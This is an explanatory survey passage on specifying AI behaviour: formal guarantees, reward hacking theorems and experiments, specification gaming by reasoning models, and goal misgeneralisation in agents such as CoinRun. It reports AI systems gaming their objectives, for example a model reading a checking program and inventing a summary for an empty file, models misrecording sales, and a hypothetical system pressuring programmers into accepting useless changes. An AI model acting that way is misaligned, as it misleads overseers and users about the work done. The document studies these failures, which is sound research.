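A proof of compliance shows that the engineers' model of a system satisfies the specification they wrote. Within those limits, it can be extremely reliable. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI systems attempt 68 difficult Erdős problems in Lean, and assumed that a system might cheat, for instance by redefining a term so that the conjecture became trivially true. Their checker accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to a trusted copy. The people running the test have to trust the Lean kernel, the checking program and the isolated environment it runs in, but not the AI system.

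They also have to trust the statement, and the method for this was less mechanical. Bloom read each of the 18 statements that an automatic process had translated into Lean. Where a problem allowed several interpretations, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

Some researchers want to build AI safety on guarantees of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

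The argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including rare ones that nobody thought to test. Capable systems may also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. And people can check a proof without understanding the system that produced it, just as the Lean kernel can check Aristotle's proofs regardless of how Aristotle found them.

A common objection to such guarantees is that they move the difficulty into the specification. The forklift's controller satisfied its formula, as guaranteed, and so would a verified function that always returned an empty list. Mathematicians misstate their own problems even with unusually precise language, and "do not harm people" is far less precise than a mathematical term like "density".

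Proponents reply that a safety specification only has to rule out certain harms, not describe everything people want, and that it can err on the side of caution. The manager could leave the list of wishes unfinished and write down only a limit on the robot's speed near people. Experts could also spend months on one such limit and use it for many systems, whereas nobody could spend months specifying every task that an AI system might receive.

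This reply is convincing when people can state the harm in measurable terms and doing too little is safe. A robot that satisfies a speed limit by staying in its dock is useless but harmless. The reply is much weaker for harms that people cannot list in advance. If a specification does not mention the fire exit, the robot is allowed to block it, however cautious the other rules are.

The reply also doesn't address errors in the world model. A guarantee that holds only in the model has the form A → G, where A is the assumption that the world behaves as the model describes and G is the guaranteed behavior. When a flickering sensor violated such an assumption, the forklift stopped avoiding obstacles, even though its proof of correctness remained valid. Engineers can add a monitor that detects when an assumption has failed and switches to a simple backup, such as an emergency stop. They then need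 to know that stopping is safe wherever the robot is, since a stopped robot could block the fire exit.

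## What happens when a learner optimises the wrong reward?

Few learning systems are proven to meet a specification. Most are just trained to increase a reward as far as training allows. Unlike a formula, which a run either satisfies or violates, a reward can nearly always go a little higher. A fault in the reward that is harmless early in training may therefore matter later, when the learner has found better ways to earn reward.

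Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which the learner is trained on, from the true reward, which would express what people want. In theorems and experiments, they define both, train on the proxy and use the true reward only to judge the result.

### When can a higher proxy return mean a lower true one?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

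J₁(π′) > J₁(π) but J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

A learner that moves from π to π′ improves its proxy return but does worse on the intended reward. The definition does not require π′ to be the best policy for the proxy, because training often stops before reaching it or jumps unexpectedly from one kind of behaviour to another.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, and a plan is a choice of which rooms to clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, none of the eight possible plans beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward. Leaving out the kitchen is safe because it is worth no more than either of the rooms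 that the proxy includes.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 a day to the owner. Cleaning the attic on one day in ten earns an average of 0.1 a day from the proxy and is worth 0.1 a day to the owner. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

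Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. Over the set of all stationary policies, including those that choose actions probabilistically, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives all policies the same return. A proxy that doubles every true reward is unhackable, and so is one that adds hints by the potential rule of Ng, Harada and Russell.

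The proof rests on a simple property of returns:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is therefore the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose the proxy reward is 10 for a delivery and −2 for entering a walkway, while the true rewards are 10 and −50. One more delivery with one more entry raises the proxy return by 8 and lowers the true return by 40. Whenever two reward functions assign different relative values to actions in states, some small change in F raises one return and lowers the other. A robot that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction can make that change.

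Limiting the robot to policies that are nearly the best for the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, does not help, because these sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by a different method, comparing the directions in which the two returns rise fastest. Unless those directions always agree, a small change to some policy raises one return and lowers the other.

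The theorem can fail to hold for a small set of policies, such as the eight cleaning plans, because the set may not include the bad exchange. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. They gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, just before those policies would swap places and before any other pair has changed order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts F must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and any proxy that distinguishes the two then either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

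The manager can't make much use of this escape, since the construction starts from the true reward, which the manager does not have.

However, the definition is so strict that it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that no learner would ever try. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would be a good outcome but earn a poor proxy return. They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest ignoring disagreements smaller than some tolerance.

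*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out such a tolerance for a related fault, in which the reward is right but the simulator is wrong. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets the probability of any next event wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points, the simulator and the real warehouse may still rank two policies in opposite orders. But when they do, the bound in the paper implies that with γ = 0.9 the gap between the policies' returns is at most about 0.09 in at least one of the two, where the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the figure is about 9 out of 100, because a small error in the simulator can distort the ranking more when the robot plans further ahead.

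### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

The theorem says that harm is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which it is certain. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering any one of them frees something that can raise another.
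- The proxy rewards some of the attributes and omits at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, which would raise the proxy again.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that the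 two rewarded scores start at 1 and the two omitted ones at 7, that each pair moves together, and that no score can fall below 0:

| Each rewarded score | Each omitted score | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle row, optimising the proxy gives the designers more of what they want, and anyone who checks the system then will find that it works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level.

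The loss in this example is modest because the omitted scores cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the true value falls below any given level. Their result requires that ever larger amounts of one attribute cannot make up for ever smaller amounts of another. This condition holds, for instance, in many cases where each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before.

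The model's prediction depends mostly on the assumption about resources. A warehouse robot that can save time by passing closer to people will do so if the reward leaves out their comfort. But if blocking the fire exit saves neither time nor space, the model gives no reason to expect the robot to block it. The robot in the model also optimises its reward fully, while a real learner may stop improving somewhere around the middle row.

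Relaxing the other assumptions also changes the result. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, though holding an attribute constant is hard when nobody has listed it. People can also revise the proxy as they go, always rewarding the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this brings steady improvement up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review the proxy.

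### Sudden drops as learners improve

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable learners do more damage with a faulty reward. Their four simulated tasks were directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards of three kinds for these tasks and trained neural networks of increasing size on each.

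| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the networks passed a certain size. One of these cases involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car join, which slows the traffic a little. Larger networks stop it on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the motorway then don't have to brake, so the average speed rises, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

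Nothing in the results from smaller networks pointed to this. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies had been obviously bad, by measuring how closely the proxy and the true reward moved together across sample runs. In most cases the two had a strong positive correlation, even when training on the proxy reduced the true reward. The correlation was weaker after training than before, which makes sense if training favours behaviour on which the two rewards diverge. A designer who tests a proxy on the behaviour of an untrained robot is therefore testing it where it is most reliable.

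Besides size, training time and fineness of control also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy put too little weight on flying smoothly. As training went on, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. In the traffic task, giving the cars finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

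These were small networks in simulators, and the researchers chose what counted as the true reward. For the diabetic patient, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. Many patients would prefer that proxy to the supposed true reward.

### Reasoning models and their instructions

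More recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined how already trained models behave in eight settings where they could score well by doing something nobody wanted. The models were not learning during these tests.

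In one setting, the model must summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. A checking program, which the model can read, tests only that there are three summaries of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and made up a summary for the missing article. In another setting, the model is a sales agent on the last day of the quarter, $45,000 short of its quota. Its inbox contains one valid sale worth about $30,000 and several that it should not record, including a colleague's sale and one that still needs a chief executive's approval. Other settings include programming problems with one incorrect test, and a customer service job in which the model can send the rating link mainly to friendly customers.

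Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models, and every one gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's products.

Comparing models before and after training is more informative. The researchers tested four pairs of openly available models, in which developers had produced one model by training the other with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the settings that involved coding and rose by 43% in the others.

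Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because before the extra training some of the models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The study cannot separate two explanations for the rest. The models may have earned rewards for exploits during training and carried the habit over, or training may have taught them to reason more about how a task is scored. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the rewards that would fit the first explanation. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

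Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All the models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but in three of six cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with some.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A way out.** They told the model what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping the empty file. For the missing article, this brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well for the faulty programming tests. Overall, it helped the OpenAI and xAI models a lot and the others hardly at all.
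- **An explicit ban.** They named the exploit and told the model not to use it. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting gaming almost vanished, but on the programming problems it fell only slightly.

The sales result suggests that some of the apparent gaming was a reasonable reading of loose instructions. The original prompt made the quota the model's top priority and only told it to "avoid" large discounts and a product soon to be discontinued. A model could take these as preferences that the quota outweighed, though that reading wouldn't excuse claiming a colleague's sale. The bans also depended on knowing the exploit in advance, and the researchers expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody has a full list of exploits.

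### A cleaning robot with a known gap

Osei's cleaning gridworld has such a list, because it allows only two ways to cheat: hiding dirt, and picking it up without delivering it. Each costs 1, and the sensor counts squares that do not look dirty, so the accounts balance exactly:

gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + cost

The accounts are 2 = 0 + 2 for the robot trained on the sensor alone and 3 = 2 + 1 for the robot trained with the cost as a penalty. The second robot covered no dirt, so its remaining cost of 1 must be a piece it was still carrying at the end, although Osei writes that it abandoned none. The published figures also conflict on the gains. Both robots start from the same floor and finish with a sensor score of 23, so their gains must be equal, not 2 and 3.

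The balance follows from the rules of the gridworld and does not depend on these figures. It implies that if the total cost were strictly capped at K, the true score would be within K of the gain in sensor score in every episode. Osei did not train a robot under such a cap. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty alone, because the penalised robot also had demonstrations and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500.

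### Are most imperfections harmless?

Every written objective leaves something out, but many trained systems work well anyway. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Four of the nine proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the plane in the game Riverraid for surviving and penalised it for shooting, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but survived so much longer that they scored more points.

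The theorem on hackability cannot resolve this objection, because it classes almost every proxy as hackable, whether good or bad. Wang and colleagues likewise call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. Separating the harmful faults from the rest requires checking whether each fault changes which policy training selects.

Write the proxy return as the true return plus an error, J₁ = J₂ + E. If π is truly better than π′, the proxy prefers π′ exactly when

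E(π′) − E(π) > J₂(π) − J₂(π′)

A learner picks the worse of two policies only when the error in its reward favours that policy by more than the policy is truly worse. An error that is the same for every policy therefore never changes the choice. The warehouse robot earned 8 for cutting across a pedestrian's path and 3 for waiting. If the manager would put the harm of cutting across at c, the true returns are 8 − c and 3, and leaving c out changes the choice between these two policies only if c is greater than 5.

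So the objection holds for most imperfections at any given moment. But the inequality depends on which policies the learner can find and what the environment allows, and both can change while the reward stays the same. In the traffic experiment, stopping the car on the slip road would always have earned more reward, but the smaller networks did not learn to do it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes teams of agents that learned to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents received a reward for each point of damage to an enemy's health or shield. Damage is a sensible stand-in for victory when enemies stay damaged, but the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recover over time. Against Protoss units, the agents learned to hold back when they could have won, let the shields recover and shoot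 at them again.

A novelty reward in the game Pokémon Red went wrong in a similar way. The designer wanted the agent to explore, so he or she rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had seen before. The agent left the first building and then stayed in one spot outside, where moving water and flowers kept producing new screens. The designer easily fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the map.

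A practical test also needs a standard for "worse". *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. This definition ignores harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, and it fits a manager's practical concern about whether a new robot would be worse than the present arrangement. However, it doesn't count a proxy as hackable if the resulting robot is slightly better than the present arrangement but far worse than it could have been.

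### One behaviour, two causes

Even when a trained system plainly does the wrong thing, its behaviour does not show whether the reward is to blame. Jueng demonstrates this with the small grid of one goal and two pits. The pits normally carry a penalty of 10. The table adds what happens when somebody changes that penalty into a reward:

| Reward for a pit | Return for going to the pit | Return for going to the goal | Best policy | What the agent learned |
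|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | pit, in all 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | pit, in all 10 runs |

With +20, the agent does exactly what it is rewarded for, and only changing the reward will help. With +5, the agent earns less than it could because it finds the nearer pit before it learns about the goal. Jueng attributes this to poor exploration, not misspecification, and admits first mistaking it for reward hacking.

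That diagnosis is correct about the best policy but slightly understates the reward's role in the failure. The same kind of agent found the goal when the pits carried their normal penalty, so the change to +5 contributed. It left the best policy the same but misled the learner as it searched for that policy. This is why Skalse and colleagues wanted a definition that covers mediocre policies as well as the best one. Correcting the reward or improving exploration could each fix the +5 case, but in the +20 case better exploration would only take the agent to the pit sooner.

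Jueng could compute the best policy because the grid has only 25 squares. For a warehouse, engineers can do something simpler and score the intended behaviour with the written reward. They steer the robot by hand along the route the manager wants, waiting for pedestrians, and compare its return with that of the trained policy. If the hand-steered trips score higher, the learner has failed to find a better policy and needs more or different training. If they score lower, the reward gives a higher return to the wrong behaviour. Even when the hand-steered trips score higher, the reward may still be flawed, since some worse behaviour that the learner has not yet found might score higher than both.

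## If the specification is right, does the system learn the intended goal?

A correct reward function does not guarantee that a system trained on it will pursue the intended goal. The warehouse robot that learned to yield to orange vests, rather than to people, received no penalties during training because everyone it met wore a vest.

This is goal misgeneralisation, which differs from other failures in new situations because the system remains capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task, for instance with a little extra training. They say this definition is provisional.

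### Competent but wrong

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It kept getting penalties, although its input included the rewards it had just received, and it scored far worse than a policy that moves at random.

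When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was incompetence, whereas following the wrong bot takes skill. Getting stuck also did less damage, because an agent that gets nowhere scores around zero.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations and proposed a numerical way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. The method compares how likely a trajectory is to come from an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it is to come from a policy without one. In a small gridworld, the estimated probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

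A policy that reaches the right goal also scores above 99.9%, so the definition also requires a misgeneralising policy to earn low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be. The paper adds that the calculation soon becomes impractical outside small environments.

### Why the training data cannot settle the goal

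Shah and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a program that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by adding the cost and the number of stops, each multiplied by a weight, plus a third weight if the flight is at night. The customer, Alice, has true weights of −1, −5 and −3. The program learns 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive night flights.

| Flights on offer | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
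|---|---|---|
| **First booking:** cost 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **Second booking:** cost 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

The flight Alice picked each time (in bold) scores highest under both sets of weights, so the program reproduces all her choices. Suppose an airline then offers two non-stop flights, one by day for 3 and one by night for 9. They score −3 and −12 under Alice's weights but 3 and 11 under the learned weights, so the program books the expensive night flight.

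Both records of Alice's choices are accurate, but neither includes a non-stop flight by day. When several solutions fit the data, the result depends on chance and on the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to settle on some solutions before others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective outside that environment. A designer cannot use the proof to predict which of the two the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour substitute objectives that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

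### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

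Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more such levels helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere.

The success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still got it in 59% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

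Running to the right was only part of what the agents had learned. Each agent had two components, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going, away from the place where its estimated reward was highest.

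Training on a few varied levels does not always teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues retrained them with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without a reward function. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten example conversations in which it evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model asked for their values before it answered. The instructions were to give the answer once it had every value.

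Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, however, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it gave the right answer, 8. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first. All ten examples were as consistent with that goal as with the intended one.

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They did not design the example with the spheres, which came from an existing agent.

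### Can anyone predict which goal a system will learn?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's learned goal from its training history. They trained agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again on a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first.

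Nothing in training determined these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference for shape over colour may therefore not carry over to another game.

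Preferences from the first round also survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the rewarded object until their sum reaches a fixed level. A simplified version, in which every feature starts at 0 and rises equally fast, shows how it works. Let the level be 10:

| Training | Cross | Black | Red |
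|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Black cross first | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the second round begins, a red cross is already worth 5 because of its shape, so the agent has less left to learn about red. An agent with this history would prefer a black ring, worth 5, to a red ring, worth 2.5, even though its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn or confuse than others. It describes each agent with 10 numbers, while the agent's network has 4.8 million. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one round of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two rounds. However, a version that left out the order of the rounds did nearly as well, and all the agents shared one network design and one learning algorithm. Brown and Young hope to extend the approach to large AI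 systems, which developers also train in stages, but have not yet done so.

### Making the rare cases count

More varied training works only if it includes situations where the goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when those situations are present but rare.

Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is outside its usual corner in 1 of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at most 0.001 less than the best possible policy. In practice, training only gets close to the best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, which could earn nothing in mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere.

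Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets there. Minimax regret training tries to make the policy's largest regret as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels in which the current policy has high regret. The corner policy now has a regret of up to 1 instead of 0.001, because the adversary can train it entirely on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the policy can see the whole level and training gets within 0.01 of the best result on this objective, the policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible for any mix of the levels.

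They tested the idea in three maze games. In two of them, agents trained the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels separated it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. So the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun does not apply to every game. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried worked at 1%. The strongest worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

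That method used a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. Few designers of real robots could provide such a program. A practical alternative is the highest return that any earlier version of the agent achieved in the level. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, the agents rarely achieved a high return by luck, so this estimate was too low and misled the adversary. With this estimate, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs a way to create a level that separates the goals if no training level does.

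Another remedy, suggested by Shah and colleagues, is to keep several policies that all fit the training data and ask a person when they disagree. In the warehouse, a policy that yields to vests and one that yields to people would disagree about a visitor in a grey coat. But a robot that acts only when all the policies agree may hardly ever act.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes training policies as decision trees, which people can read. Its case study uses a grid where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. Someone reading the tree can check whether its conditions refer to the goal or just to the corner.

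### Do formulas help?

Writing the CoinRun objective as F coin ("eventually the agent has the coin") would not have prevented the failure, because an agent that runs to the end of every training level also satisfies that formula. Formulas are more useful for testing. Some agents take a formula as part of their input, so one policy can attempt many tasks, and researchers can test it on formulas it has never seen.

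Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, built a set of such tests. In one environment, an agent moves around a grid of letters. In another, a robot drives among coloured zones, and in a third, a robot arm reaches into coloured regions. A typical formula is ¬green U (blue ∧ F yellow), which means "avoid green until you reach blue, and reach yellow then or later". They compared five methods, first on formulas of the kind used in training and then on unseen ones:

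| Method | What the policy works from | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | what remains of the formula | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals chosen by a search | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | a summary of the automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
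| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited range of training formulas, which left the policies with poor representations of new ones. GenZ-LTL avoids most of this because each subgoal resembles those seen in training, even when the whole formula is new.

The unseen formulas were also longer, and successful runs took roughly twice as many steps on them. If the risk of failure per step stayed the same, doubling the steps would square the success rate. Squaring DeepLTL's rates gives 69%, 71% and 96%, which almost exactly match its actual results, so its drop may have little to do with novelty. LTL2Action did fail to generalise, because its results were far below the 35%, 34% and 14% that squaring gives.

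These figures do not show whether the agents pursued a wrong goal. Guo and colleagues classify each failed run as a violation, where the agent enters a forbidden region, or a timeout. On unseen formulas in the letter grid, LTL2Action violated the formula in 23% of runs and timed out in 76%, which looks more like inability than a wrong goal. GCRL-LTL's failures with the arm were nearly all violations, which could come from either inability or a wrong goal. A better test would check which other formulas a failed run satisfies. An agent that is told to avoid green but carefully avoids yellow instead, as many training formulas required, is competently following the wrong instruction.

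The benchmark also cannot reproduce the CoinRun failure, because it puts the letters and zones in new places every episode, in both training and testing. This is good training practice, but it removes one of the best-documented ways a system can learn a wrong goal.

### Are the training levels part of the specification?

Researchers disagree about whether the specification is to blame for the CoinRun failure. The reward of 10 for the coin was correct, but the designers also chose the levels, and in every one of them running to the right earned the reward.

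*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that the training levels are part of the objective. If training finds a policy with the highest possible reward and that policy still misbehaves after deployment, the objective must have been wrong. If the policy did not earn the highest reward, the fault lies in imperfect optimisation. On this view, CoinRun's real objective was "get the coin in levels where it is at the end", which was not what the designers wanted.

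A critic replied that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so this view would count practically every problem after deployment as a specification failure. The post's author answered that the environments don't have to match, as long as the whole training procedure is robust to the differences that matter. In a later update, the author accepted that others use "inner alignment failure" for any error of generalisation, and called that a reasonable way to divide the subject but said the names were misleading.

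Langosco and colleagues take the narrower view that the specification is the reward function alone. They write that under a misspecified reward, the system does something unintended that scores highly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system scores poorly on the reward used to train it. An agent that runs past the coin gets 0 out of 10, so the reward function correctly scores this as a failure.

A commenter on *Pop quiz*, a post about these categories, objects that a reward the agent never received cannot have influenced what it learned. The reward the function would have given for a coin in the middle of a level therefore does not explain the agent's behavior. The commenter is right, and for the same reason, correcting the reward for such levels would do nothing unless the agent trains on them.

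Under both views, the repair for CoinRun is to move the coin in some of the levels. The broader view is a useful reminder to review training situations as carefully as reward terms. But the narrower view is better for finding the right repair, because an engineer who hears "specification failure" will probably start by editing the reward function, which would be wasted effort here.

Bad objectives are harder to distinguish from wrong generalisation when people give the rewards. *Pop quiz* describes an AI system that writes changes to software and earns a reward when a programmer accepts one. In training, the programmers accept only useful changes. After deployment, the system forces people to accept useless ones. The system generalised wrongly if the objective was "write changes that programmers judge useful", but the objective was bad if it was "get people to accept changes". Most of a group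 of more than ten alignment researchers blamed the objective. When they were also told that the system had been useful in training only as a trick, almost all of them blamed the learning, even though both descriptions fit the same case.

### Telling the two causes apart

When a program computes the reward, engineers can score the bad behaviour with that reward to check whether it is at fault. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because a learned reward function rewarded them for being there. Their behaviour scored highly, so the reward was at fault.

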